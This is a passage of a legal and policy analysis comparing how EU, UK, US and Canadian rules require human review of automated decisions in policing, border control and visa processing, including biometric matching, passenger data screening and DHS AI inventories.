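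Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will think giving notice is enough to meet the duty, perhaps with a line in the manual or a pop-up reminding officers that the system can be wrong. They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so providers must find out whether their warnings work. They also read Article 26 together with Article 14, and conclude that deployers must raise awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. This makes sense as policy, but a police force could reply that Article 26 does not mention automation bias and that the legislature could easily have added it.

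Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong approval proves little, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what an authority told its reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. In the student case, the time stamps would have given such an expert ample evidence.

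Showing that a reviewer was biased also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider calls it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law may use yet another standard. The problem is smaller for face matches, because fingerprints or documents can usually establish who someone was. It is much greater for risk scores, because nobody can find out whether a traveller turned away at the border would have overstayed.

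Article 14 addresses the risk of trusting a system too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. A provider could therefore protect itself by designing a system that encourages reviewers to reject more of its outputs. That would cause harm if, for instance, an officer dismissed a correct alert about an abducted child.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing the actual oversight arrangement may be the best safeguard, though they doubt that the EU would impose the cost of this for every high-risk system. They also warn that an authority could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the official's decision depended decisively on the software's output.

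### Two people for every biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter, human-in-the-loop rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the rule achieves depends on whether the two people check matches "separately". Suppose that a system produces 100 false matches and that the first checker misses 20 of them. If the second examines those 20 afresh and also misses 20%, 4 get past both. If the second copies the first, all 20 do. If the second copies the first on 10 of the 20 and examines the other 10 afresh, the 10 copied matches and 2 of the others get through, making 12 in total.

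Two people who check honestly and separately may still miss more than 4% of false matches, because some are harder to spot than others. Suppose 10 of the 100 false matches are such close lookalikes that everybody misses them, and each checker also misses 10 of the other 90, for a total of 20% each. Together they miss all 10 lookalikes and about 1 of the others, so 11 get through. Adding a third checker would hardly help with the lookalikes, but comparing fingerprints or dates of birth would.

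The second checker should therefore not see the first one's verdict or know that a senior colleague has already approved the match. The Act does not explicitly require this. Under its preamble, the system's operator can be one of the two checkers, and an automatic log entry is a sufficient record of each check. Such a log might appear compliant even if both approvals were clicks made a few seconds apart from the same desk.

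Requiring two people to agree also increases the share of genuine matches that are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of genuine matches by mistake, the pair will reject nearly 10% of them (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). When police are looking for a missing child, a missed match could be worse than a mistaken stop.

The rule also has a large exception: it does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. That assessment must come from the law, so a police force cannot invoke the exception on its own because it is short of staff. Where a law uses the exception, it is unclear whether one person must still confirm the match, because the wording removes the requirement for separate verification by two people without replacing it. A force would be prudent to keep one competent checker, because other parts of the Act still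 prevent it from relying on the match alone.

### When a match is the only evidence

Article 5(3) bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based solely on the output of live facial recognition. Article 26(10) applies the same ban to retrospective searches.

Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated *processing*, so the restriction does not apply when a human meaningfully reviews the decision. The AI Act's bans refer instead to the system's *output*, and this slight difference in wording may matter. If an officer carefully compares the two photographs, agrees with the software and makes an arrest, a human has taken part, but the only evidence is still the resemblance the software found. The bans can reasonably be read as requiring further evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in town that day. The text does not settle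 the point, and a police force could argue that the officer's own comparison is enough.

Police also need permission to use these systems. For live recognition, a judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police may start without permission, but Solarczyk Krausová explains that they must request it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete all the data and results. The authority approves the operation as a whole and does not check individual matches, so its approval cannot replace a reviewer.

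Police must request authorisation for retrospective searches aimed at a particular suspect or convicted person, either beforehand or within 48 hours. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, they need no authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect, provided that the search is based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exception covers much everyday police work. For example, a detective who has footage of a man smashing a shop window can run the man's face through the database without authorisation.

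Both time limits apply to the request, and the Act does not say how quickly the authority must answer. If police switch on live recognition at 6 p.m. on a Friday, they have until 6 p.m. on Saturday to apply. If the authority refused on Monday, the police would have to delete the data, but the refusal could not undo a stop they had made on Friday night.

The Act does not require prior authorisation for ordinary identity checks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, part of the Act's preamble, officers may use information systems to identify a person in front of them who refuses to give a name or cannot prove their identity. Parts of Article 5 and Article 26(10) do not fully bind police in Ireland and Denmark because both countries have opt-outs from EU police cooperation.

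### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

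Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR, whose right to information about a system's logic covers decisions that are solely automated. Suppose software gives a visa applicant a high risk score, and an official then interviews the applicant and refuses the visa because the bank statements look inconsistent. A human made the decision, so the GDPR right may not help. Under Article 86, the applicant could learn that the score led to the interview and that the bank statements led to the refusal, and could then send better statements.

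The right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Nor does it apply where EU law already provides the same right, or where the provider has classified the system as exempt. EU or national law can also restrict it, which is likely to matter most in policing.

People can request an explanation only if they know that an authority used AI. Deployers normally have to tell them, but for law enforcement, Article 26 refers instead to the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive, which national law can limit.

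### Whether the exemptions are justified

Supporters of the exemptions argue that most AI in a police station or visa office does clerical work. Solarczyk Krausová argues that a tool that searches 48 hours of footage for a red jacket falls outside the high-risk category because it retrieves material for an officer to assess. She thinks treating it as high-risk would cause administrative paralysis. The Czech Interior Ministry funded her research under a project to develop an AI search tool for video and photographs, so she knows the subject well but is not a detached observer.

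She also identifies the main weakness of such tools, which she calls "silent omission". If the software misses the one clip that shows somebody else in a red jacket, the officer never sees it, and the suspect's lawyer may not either. She recommends repeating searches in different words, combining several models and checking random samples of the footage the software left out. These precautions are sensible, but the Act does not require them if the tool is not high-risk.

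Laux and Ruschemeier object to the exemption in Article 6(3) because it relies on the provider's judgement and ignores automation bias. A tool that only comments on a finished human assessment may still lead the official to change it. They also point out that it is unclear how anyone could prove that the software had not influenced the official. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption avoids the duty that would have addressed the bias.

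The exception to the two-person rule is harder to defend as it stands, because it can be used in the fields where remote biometric identification is most common and a mistake can lead to detention. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a guide to high-risk policing systems, describes "a significant degree of power imbalance" between the police and the people concerned. Tracol, a lawyer at the EU agency Eurojust writing in a personal capacity, similarly criticises the live recognition ban as partial, with "many broad exceptions".

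Speed is the best argument for the exception. An officer who gets a live alert has to respond before the person disappears into the crowd, and a small border post may have only one trained checker on duty at night. Neither reason justifies a general exception for retrospective searches, where the photograph can usually wait until morning and a colleague elsewhere can check it remotely. Tracol lists 16 EU countries whose police already use retrospective searches. A national law that waived the second check only for urgent cases would meet most of the practical objections and keep the protection in all other cases.

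### What applies now and what comes later

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Its rules include the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone, the limits on live facial recognition, the 24-hour deadline and the ban on adverse decisions based solely on a live match. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level.

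The EU postponed the rest through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This law is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Articles 6, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III. This delays the two-person rule, the 48-hour deadline and the ban on acting solely on a retrospective match. A police force that arrests someone on such a match before then does not breach Article 26, although it may breach the Law Enforcement Directive or national rules on arrest. The EU delayed the duties so that technical standards could be ready first.

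The amending law did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An authority that receives a request before then has a plausible argument for refusing it.

Systems that enter service before December 2027 have longer to comply. The high-risk duties apply to them only once their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A border agency could therefore buy a risk-scoring tool in 2026 and run it unchanged for almost four years before having to meet Article 14.

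AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and policing have the latest deadline. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Article 5's bans apply to them in the meantime. A component added in autumn 2027 appears to fall under the general rule for public authorities, so it would have to comply by August 2030, several months before the older components.

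## Establishing what UK, US and Canadian rules require

The United Kingdom kept the EU's data protection rules when it left the Union, but relaxed the rule on automated decisions in February 2026. The United States has no general right to a human decision, and federal agencies instead follow a White House memorandum. Canada relies on a government directive that covers many more kinds of software than the American memorandum. An authority in any of these countries needs to know what triggers human review, whether the review must happen before the software's output takes effect, who can waive it, and what happens if nobody carries it out.

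### The UK's move from a ban to safeguards

UK law used to prohibit software from making most decisions with serious effects on its own, much as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR still does. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, so the old rule still governs a visa application that software refused in January 2026.

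Suppose Home Office software refuses a visitor visa because the applicant's income looks too low for the trip. Under the old rule, the department would normally have needed a law that authorised software to decide alone. The department can now let the software decide alone if the decision uses no sensitive data and the applicant gets four safeguards. The department must tell the applicant about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result.

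The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on these safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM). Under *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), applicants should learn which factors led to their own refusal, and a general description of the system is not enough. The department has one month to respond to a challenge and can take two more months if the case is complex. Someone who needs a visa for a wedding in three weeks might therefore not get a human review until after the wedding.

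The old restriction still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as a face match. Software may make these decisions alone only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Otherwise, a human must take a meaningful part in the decision before it takes effect.

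### What counts as human involvement in the UK

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) provides much of the detail. Its standard for reviewers resembles the one in the EU guidelines, but the ICO also expects reviewers to understand the system's logic and limits.

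The reviewer also has to act in every case, before the authority applies the decision. If a caseworker spot-checks one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still solely automated. Typing in the applicant's data doesn't count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens before anyone applies.

The ICO treats some automatic results as decisions a human made in advance, such as when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others. By the same reasoning, a passport gate that rejects expired passports is applying a human rule. Risk scores are different because the software has to evaluate each person to produce the score, and the ICO treats that kind of evaluation as a decision. An authority would therefore have a poor argument if it claimed that an official had already made the decision by choosing to refuse everyone who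 scores above 80.

Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. Recruitment differs from border control, but a border agency that describes its tool the same way should check how its officers actually use the output.

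Records make that check possible, and the ICO's *Human review*, a guide to what its auditors look for, recommends logging every override and the reasons for it. It also recommends keeping caseloads small enough for reviewers to give each case appropriate time.

The detailed guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on the subject as forthcoming. The Secretary of State can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could approve a quick check that the ICO would reject, or rule out one that it would accept.

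### Police decisions that a human reconsiders later

A separate part of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which the 2025 Act also amended, governs police work. Sections 50A to 50D largely follow the new general rules but apply only to decisions with adverse effects. A police force may let software make such a decision alone if the decision uses no sensitive data and the force provides the same four safeguards. If the decision does use sensitive data, the force needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

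Section 50C allows police to drop the four safeguards when this is required to avoid harming an investigation, to protect public or national security, to avoid obstructing an official inquiry, or to protect other people's rights. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

For example, software might link a car to a drug-smuggling route and automatically order patrols to stop it. The police don't tell the driver, because that would ruin the investigation. An officer reconsiders the order later, possibly after a patrol has already stopped the car.

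Section 50C obliges the force to review the order unprompted, which is an advantage over the ordinary safeguards because a driver who doesn't know about the order can't ask for a human to review it. But the force itself judges whether the exemption applies, and the section doesn't require a judge or any other outsider to agree. It also doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises organisations to watch for guidance and court rulings on what "reasonably practicable" means. Until there are some, a force would be wise to set its own deadline and to schedule the review before the first stop wherever it can.

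The exemption removes the safeguards but not the restriction on sensitive data. Even in a secret investigation, a police force therefore needs consent or an authorising law to let software act alone on a face match. If it has neither, an officer must take a meaningful part in the decision before the force acts on the match.

Police should be careful about which ICO guidance they follow. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, part of the ICO's guide for police, still sets out the old rule that every significant automated decision must be authorised by law, although the page carries a notice that it is under review. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), updated in June 2026, correctly explains that police can now automate decisions in more circumstances.

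The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An analyst who could have removed a name from a list but never opened the list would arguably be enough to meet this test, but not the test for police. The weaker test can also apply to police in joint operations with the intelligence services, because they can work under the services' data protection rules if national security requires it and the Home Secretary approves.

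If an authority leaves out a safeguard, the ICO can investigate and fine it, and the 2025 Act gave the ICO the power to compel witnesses to attend interviews. The affected person can also go to court. But a decision is not unlawful merely because no human was involved, as long as it uses no sensitive data and the safeguards are in place.

### The US test for high-impact AI

No general US law entitles people to have a human decide their case. But the Constitution and the laws on particular benefits or hearings can require an official to hear someone. Courts can also strike down an agency's action as arbitrary, as one did with the termination of Akshar Patel's student record. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is the main statement of what federal agencies must do when they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White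 House office that oversees federal agencies, issued this memorandum, known as M-25-21, on 3 April 2025.

The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that law enforcement systems for biometric identification, crime forecasting and social media monitoring are high-impact. It presumes the same of systems for risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, including assessments about asylum and detention.

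Human oversight does not automatically take a system out of the high-impact category, but an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for any decision. Human review matters here because, as in *SCHUFA*, much depends on whether officers weigh the output against other evidence or simply follow it. An output can be "a principal basis" without being the only one, so other evidence in the file does not settle the matter.

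The memorandum doesn't apply to state and local police or to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by humans, so it probably wouldn't cover the 2025 sweep of student records.

### Minimum practices, waivers and pilots

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review that assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it and train its operators to interpret the output.

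The agency must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable. The memorandum does not require a human to approve each output beforehand. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for human approval. That reasoning would rarely apply to a visa application, but the agency decides which form of oversight is suitable.

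Agencies must, "when appropriate", give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency can use its existing appeals process for this, so a traveller whom an officer turns away because of a false match might get a review only after missing the flight.

Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. They must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary. They can't delegate the decision to anyone more junior, but they work for the agency that wants to use the system.

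Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. A month-long trial at two airport lanes would easily count as limited, but a tool that officers use across the country for a year would not, even if the agency called it a pilot.

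Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person cannot sue an agency simply for breaching it. Enforcement depends mostly on the agencies themselves, OMB, and outsiders who read the lists of AI systems that agencies must publish every year.

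### How Homeland Security met the deadline

In February 2025, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported that the department had initially left 66 uses of AI off these lists, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

DHS published its next list in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but then "determined not". For most of the 46, DHS argued that the technology only supported decisions. One of them was ELITE, a tool that extracts information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. DHS said the tool's outputs were limited to address data. That classification is open to question, because an address can determine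 which homes officers visit even though it is not a reason to detain anyone.

Some systems that DHS did class as high-impact were in use without the required practices. Just over two months before the deadline, ICE's face-matching app Mobile Fortify had no completed impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had generally filled in the risk management sections, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports, but it had also reclassified several systems, and some safeguard information had disappeared. Customs and Border Protection stopped classing its mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had previously completed. Tom Bowman of the Center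 for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said this "may be the most troubling entry in the set".

ICE moved its licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, again without explanation, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It then deleted every safeguard field. In January those fields had all been marked "in-progress", so ICE had been using the tool for months with the safeguards unfinished. Pilot status would exempt the tool from the minimum practices only if its use is limited and the chief AI officer has certified it.

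Other changes were more defensible. DHS downgraded a database that immigration officers search when screening visa applications, explaining that it worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. The Transportation Security Administration raised one of its screening tools to high-impact and described the safeguards, but marked the appeal process "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel. The agency could reply that appeals are mandatory only "when appropriate", but it published no reason why one would be inappropriate here.

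An agency may have kept a safeguard even if it left the field blank, and filling in the field does not prove that the safeguard works. The list also does not show whether DHS switched off non-compliant systems in April or kept them running until the paperwork was ready. Missing entries matter more here than they would under a law that gave people a right to an explanation, because the public cannot enforce the memorandum directly.

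### The department's own directives

DHS has also had stricter rules of its own. A 2023 directive prohibited staff from using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, and required a person to review possible matches first. A broader AI directive from January 2025 similarly restricted reliance on AI output alone.

It is unclear whether either directive remains in force. The department can replace or withdraw an internal directive without Congress's approval, so a past directive is weak evidence of what officers must do today. A lawyer or supervisor who wants to rely on either should ask DHS for the current signed version and any later instructions that change it. Their status matters because M-25-21 requires suitable oversight but does not prohibit officers from acting on a match alone.

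### Police facial recognition in Washington and Maryland

State laws can fill part of this gap for state and local police, though they do not bind federal immigration officers. Washington's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. Police also cannot rely on a match alone to establish probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for an arrest.

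Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, also bars police from establishing probable cause with a match alone. They need additional, independently obtained evidence. A second officer's opinion that the faces look alike would not be independent, because it rests on the same two photographs.

The two states differ more in when police may search. Maryland limits searches mainly to listed serious crimes and threats to public safety, so shoplifting would not normally qualify. Washington has no comparable list for searches of stored images, but for live identification it requires a warrant, an emergency, or a court order to find a missing person or identify someone who has died. Maryland prohibits police from using live identification.

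Maryland's approach protects people even when the reviewer is wrong, because the match has to fit other evidence. Washington's human review requirement applies more broadly, because it also covers decisions by agencies other than the police. A state that wanted strong protection could combine the two.

### Canada's four impact levels

In Canada, the amount of human involvement required depends on how much harm a system could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they start using a system. The assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four levels.

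| Level | Expected impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, easily reversed | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| 2 | Moderate, likely to be reversible | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| 3 | High, difficult to reverse | Humans take part at defined points and make the final decision |
| 4 | Very high, irreversible | Humans take part at defined points and make the final decision |

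A tool that approves straightforward permit renewals might score at level 2 and run by itself. One that recommends whom to remove from the country should score at level 3 or 4, so an official would have to decide. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and may be tempted to understate the risks. Publication lets outsiders object. Systems at level 2 and above also need peer review, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.

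The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any stage, including by giving an officer a score or a summary. It also covers using face recognition to select people for extra scrutiny and sorting applications by machine-defined criteria. The British Home Office's defence of its visa streaming tool would therefore not exempt a Canadian tool from the directive.

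The directive also covers simple technology such as data matching, so a Canadian department that repeated the American student sweep would probably have to assess its impact first. Systems that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, are exempt. The directive covers pilots if their results contribute to decisions about real people, whereas an American agency could claim an exemption for the same trial.

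The directive binds federal departments, so it doesn't cover provincial or municipal police forces. It doesn't apply to systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them. National security systems are also exempt, though the guide encourages departments to comply as far as security allows.

A department that wants an exception to the directive must explain why it cannot comply. Its senior officials must approve the request before it goes to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a government-wide body. This is a more independent check than an American waiver, which the agency's own chief AI officer grants. The directive is still an internal policy, so breaches lead mainly to administrative measures against the department. A person who has been treated unfairly would normally ask a court to review the decision itself.

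### The three countries compared with the EU

The table covers the general rules for public authorities. It leaves out intelligence services and the American state laws.

| | UK | US federal agencies | Canadian federal departments | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers human review | A request after a significant automated decision; for sensitive data, the lack of a legal ground for automation | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | A system at impact level 3 or 4 | A solely automated decision with serious effects; separately, a high-risk AI system |
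| Before or after the action | Usually after; before, if software may not decide alone | The agency chooses suitable oversight; appeals come after | Before | Before, unless an exception lets software decide first; two checks of biometric identifications from December 2027 |
| Who can waive it | Police can replace the safeguards with later reconsideration | The agency's chief AI officer | The Enterprise Architecture Review Board | The legislature, by passing a law with safeguards |
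| What happens if it is missing | The regulator can fine the authority, and the person can go to court | The agency must stop using the system, but the person cannot sue under the memorandum | The department faces administrative measures, and a court can review the decision | The person can complain to the regulator or go to court; regulators' powers to fine public bodies vary by country |

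## Reviewing automated flags on travellers and visa applicants

Border and visa systems often let software approve travellers and visa applicants but not refuse them. The software checks everyone against databases and risk criteria and clears the people it doesn't flag, sometimes within minutes. A human must examine each flagged case before the authority can refuse it.

One reason for this division is that a wrong refusal harms the applicant more than a wrong approval. A refused applicant may miss a job or a funeral. A wrong approval gives the applicant no reason to complain, and a border guard can still turn them back on arrival. The law only partly reflects this difference, because the GDPR also restricts favourable decisions, so an EU visa authority needs an authorising law even for automatic approvals.

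The other reason is to save officers' time. If a review takes 20 minutes and software flags 5 of every 100 applicants, reviewing those 5 takes 100 minutes, while reviewing all 100 would take more than 33 hours. But then nobody reads the papers of applicants the software doesn't flag.

### Airline passenger data

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, with the itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive, requires airlines to send these records to a passenger information unit, a national law enforcement office. According to the European Commission (2020), the records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, so reviewers have more time than an officer watching a live camera.

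Article 6 allows two kinds of automated search before a flight. The unit can compare passengers with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with preset criteria that describe how offenders tend to travel. National authorities gave the Commission examples of these criteria, including booking through an agency that traffickers use, taking a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary, and carrying luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

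If either search produces a hit, someone in the unit must review it individually "by non-automated means". The unit may then pass the case to the police, customs or another competent authority, one case at a time. The unit's reviewer decides whether the passenger deserves a closer look, and the authority that receives the case decides what to do about it. Under Article 7, that authority may not take a decision with an adverse legal or significant effect based only on the automated processing. The Commission counts further checks on arrival as an adverse effect, so in its view a human should review the hit before an officer takes the passenger aside for questions.

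In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11% of passengers, so reviewers dropped about 81% of the hits, compared with 84% in 2018. Some of the dropped hits were for people who shared a name with someone on a watchlist. Others may have matched the right person but with nothing in the booking that called for action.

These figures do not show how many of the 110 were criminals, because a confirmed hit only means the person seemed worth examining. The units often don't know either. The Commission found that police in some countries gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and slow investigations. Reviewers there can work for years without learning which confirmed hits were mistakes.

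The people the police are looking for are also very rare. According to heise online's *BKA*, German authorities processed the data of 153.7 million air passengers in 2024 and arrested 1,525 suspects, or about one per 100,000 passengers. Arrest is not the only useful result, so this isn't a success rate. But when so few passengers are wanted, even software that seldom errs will flag many innocent people.

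Supporters of the system point to the arrests. In one of the Commission's examples, a fugitive with a six-year sentence for drug offences was on a flight from outside the EU. The unit had the booking at least a day ahead, and the police were waiting when the plane landed.

### What the Court of Justice expects of reviewers

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's law on passenger data in a case (C-817/19) that reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). On 21 June 2022 the CJEU (2022) upheld the PNR Directive, but only by reading strict limits into it. The Court noted that human review had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. That share is slightly higher than the Commission's percentages for 2019 imply. Because there were so many false positives, the Court said, the system's suitability "essentially depends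 on the proper functioning" of the human check.

Some of the limits apply to the software before a reviewer sees anything. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert. They may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, so they may not use it to search for shoplifters. The preset criteria must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating facts. For instance, a rule that flags roundabout routes might leave out passengers whose direct flight was cancelled. Even a neutrally worded rule is unlawful if it puts an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage.

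The Court also ruled out self-learning systems, which can change their own criteria or the weights of those criteria without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court added that such technology could make the individual review pointless, since it might be impossible to find out why the program had flagged someone. The passenger might then be unable to challenge the result in court.

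It is less clear whether a unit may use a model that learned from past cases and that staff have since tested and frozen. Such a model no longer changes itself, so the narrowest reading of the ban does not cover it, but the Court's concern about opacity still applies. A unit using one would at least have to show its reviewers which facts produced each hit, because they cannot check a hit labelled only "high risk".

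Countries must also give reviewers objective criteria for judging a hit, and clear rules so that practice within a unit is uniform. Reviewers must use the criteria to check whether the passenger may really be involved in a relevant crime and whether the automated search is discriminatory. They must drop the case if nothing in it could support a reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the results are discriminatory.

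The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) applies the same standard at an earlier stage, to the facts on which a unit bases its targeting, so an officer's hunch is not enough. The dropped hits are a good reason for reviewers not to infer from this that anyone who fits properly drafted criteria is suspicious by definition, since most passengers the software flagged gave reviewers no cause to involve the police.

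Discrimination is harder for an individual reviewer to detect, because one file on a Moroccan passenger with a cash ticket does not show whether the rule flags Moroccans too often. Someone has to look at the hits together, but the directive forbids units to process data that reveal ethnicity or religion. Units could still compare hit rates by route, or by nationality where they have that data, and give reviewers the results.

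The Court requires units to document their reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's result. Passengers need not be told the exact criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court. The judge in such a case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

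Passengers can't use any of these rights if they are never told about a hit. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that the judgment seems to require authorities to notify people after a confirmed match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly do. The critic also notes that the Court never said how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. It evidently did not consider five in six hits too many. Under the Court's reasoning, good reviewers can even make up for inaccurate software, but officials then have to study the travel records of a great many innocent people.

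In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board was still urging countries to amend their laws as soon as possible to comply with the judgment. A unit should therefore check its procedures against the judgment as well as its national statute.

### One application through ETIAS

The EU plans to screen visitors who don't need a visa through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Travellers will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to travel to 30 European countries. The launch was due in the last quarter of 2026, but the European Commission has postponed it without setting a new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the delay on 12 August. Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported on 17 October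 that the launch still had no date and was unlikely to happen in 2026.

Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the system compares each application with EU databases, Europol and Interpol data, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there is no hit, it issues the authorisation automatically and no official reads the application.

If there is a hit, the ETIAS Central Unit, part of the border agency Frontex, has 12 hours, until 9 p.m. that day, to check whether the matching record is about the nurse. If the record is about someone else, the unit deletes the false hit and the system issues the authorisation. If it is about the nurse, or doubt remains, the application goes to a national unit, often in the country whose data produced the hit.

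The national official's options depend on the hit. If the Schengen Information System contains an alert refusing the nurse entry, or lists the passport as stolen, the official must refuse. In such a case, whoever entered the alert made the main judgement, perhaps years earlier in another country. The official can still catch a mistaken identity or an alert that should have expired, but can't reject a valid alert as too harsh.

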